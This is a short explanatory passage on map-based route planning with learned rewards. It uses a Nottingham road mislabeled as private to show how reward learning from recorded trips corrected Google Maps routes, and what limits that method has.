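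Planning on a map removes the need for resets but assumes the map is correct. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, and Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. People used the road without trouble in recorded trips, and the model learned a high enough reward for it to correct the route. This worked because the road was on the map and only mislabeled. No reward can make the planner use a road that is missing from the map.
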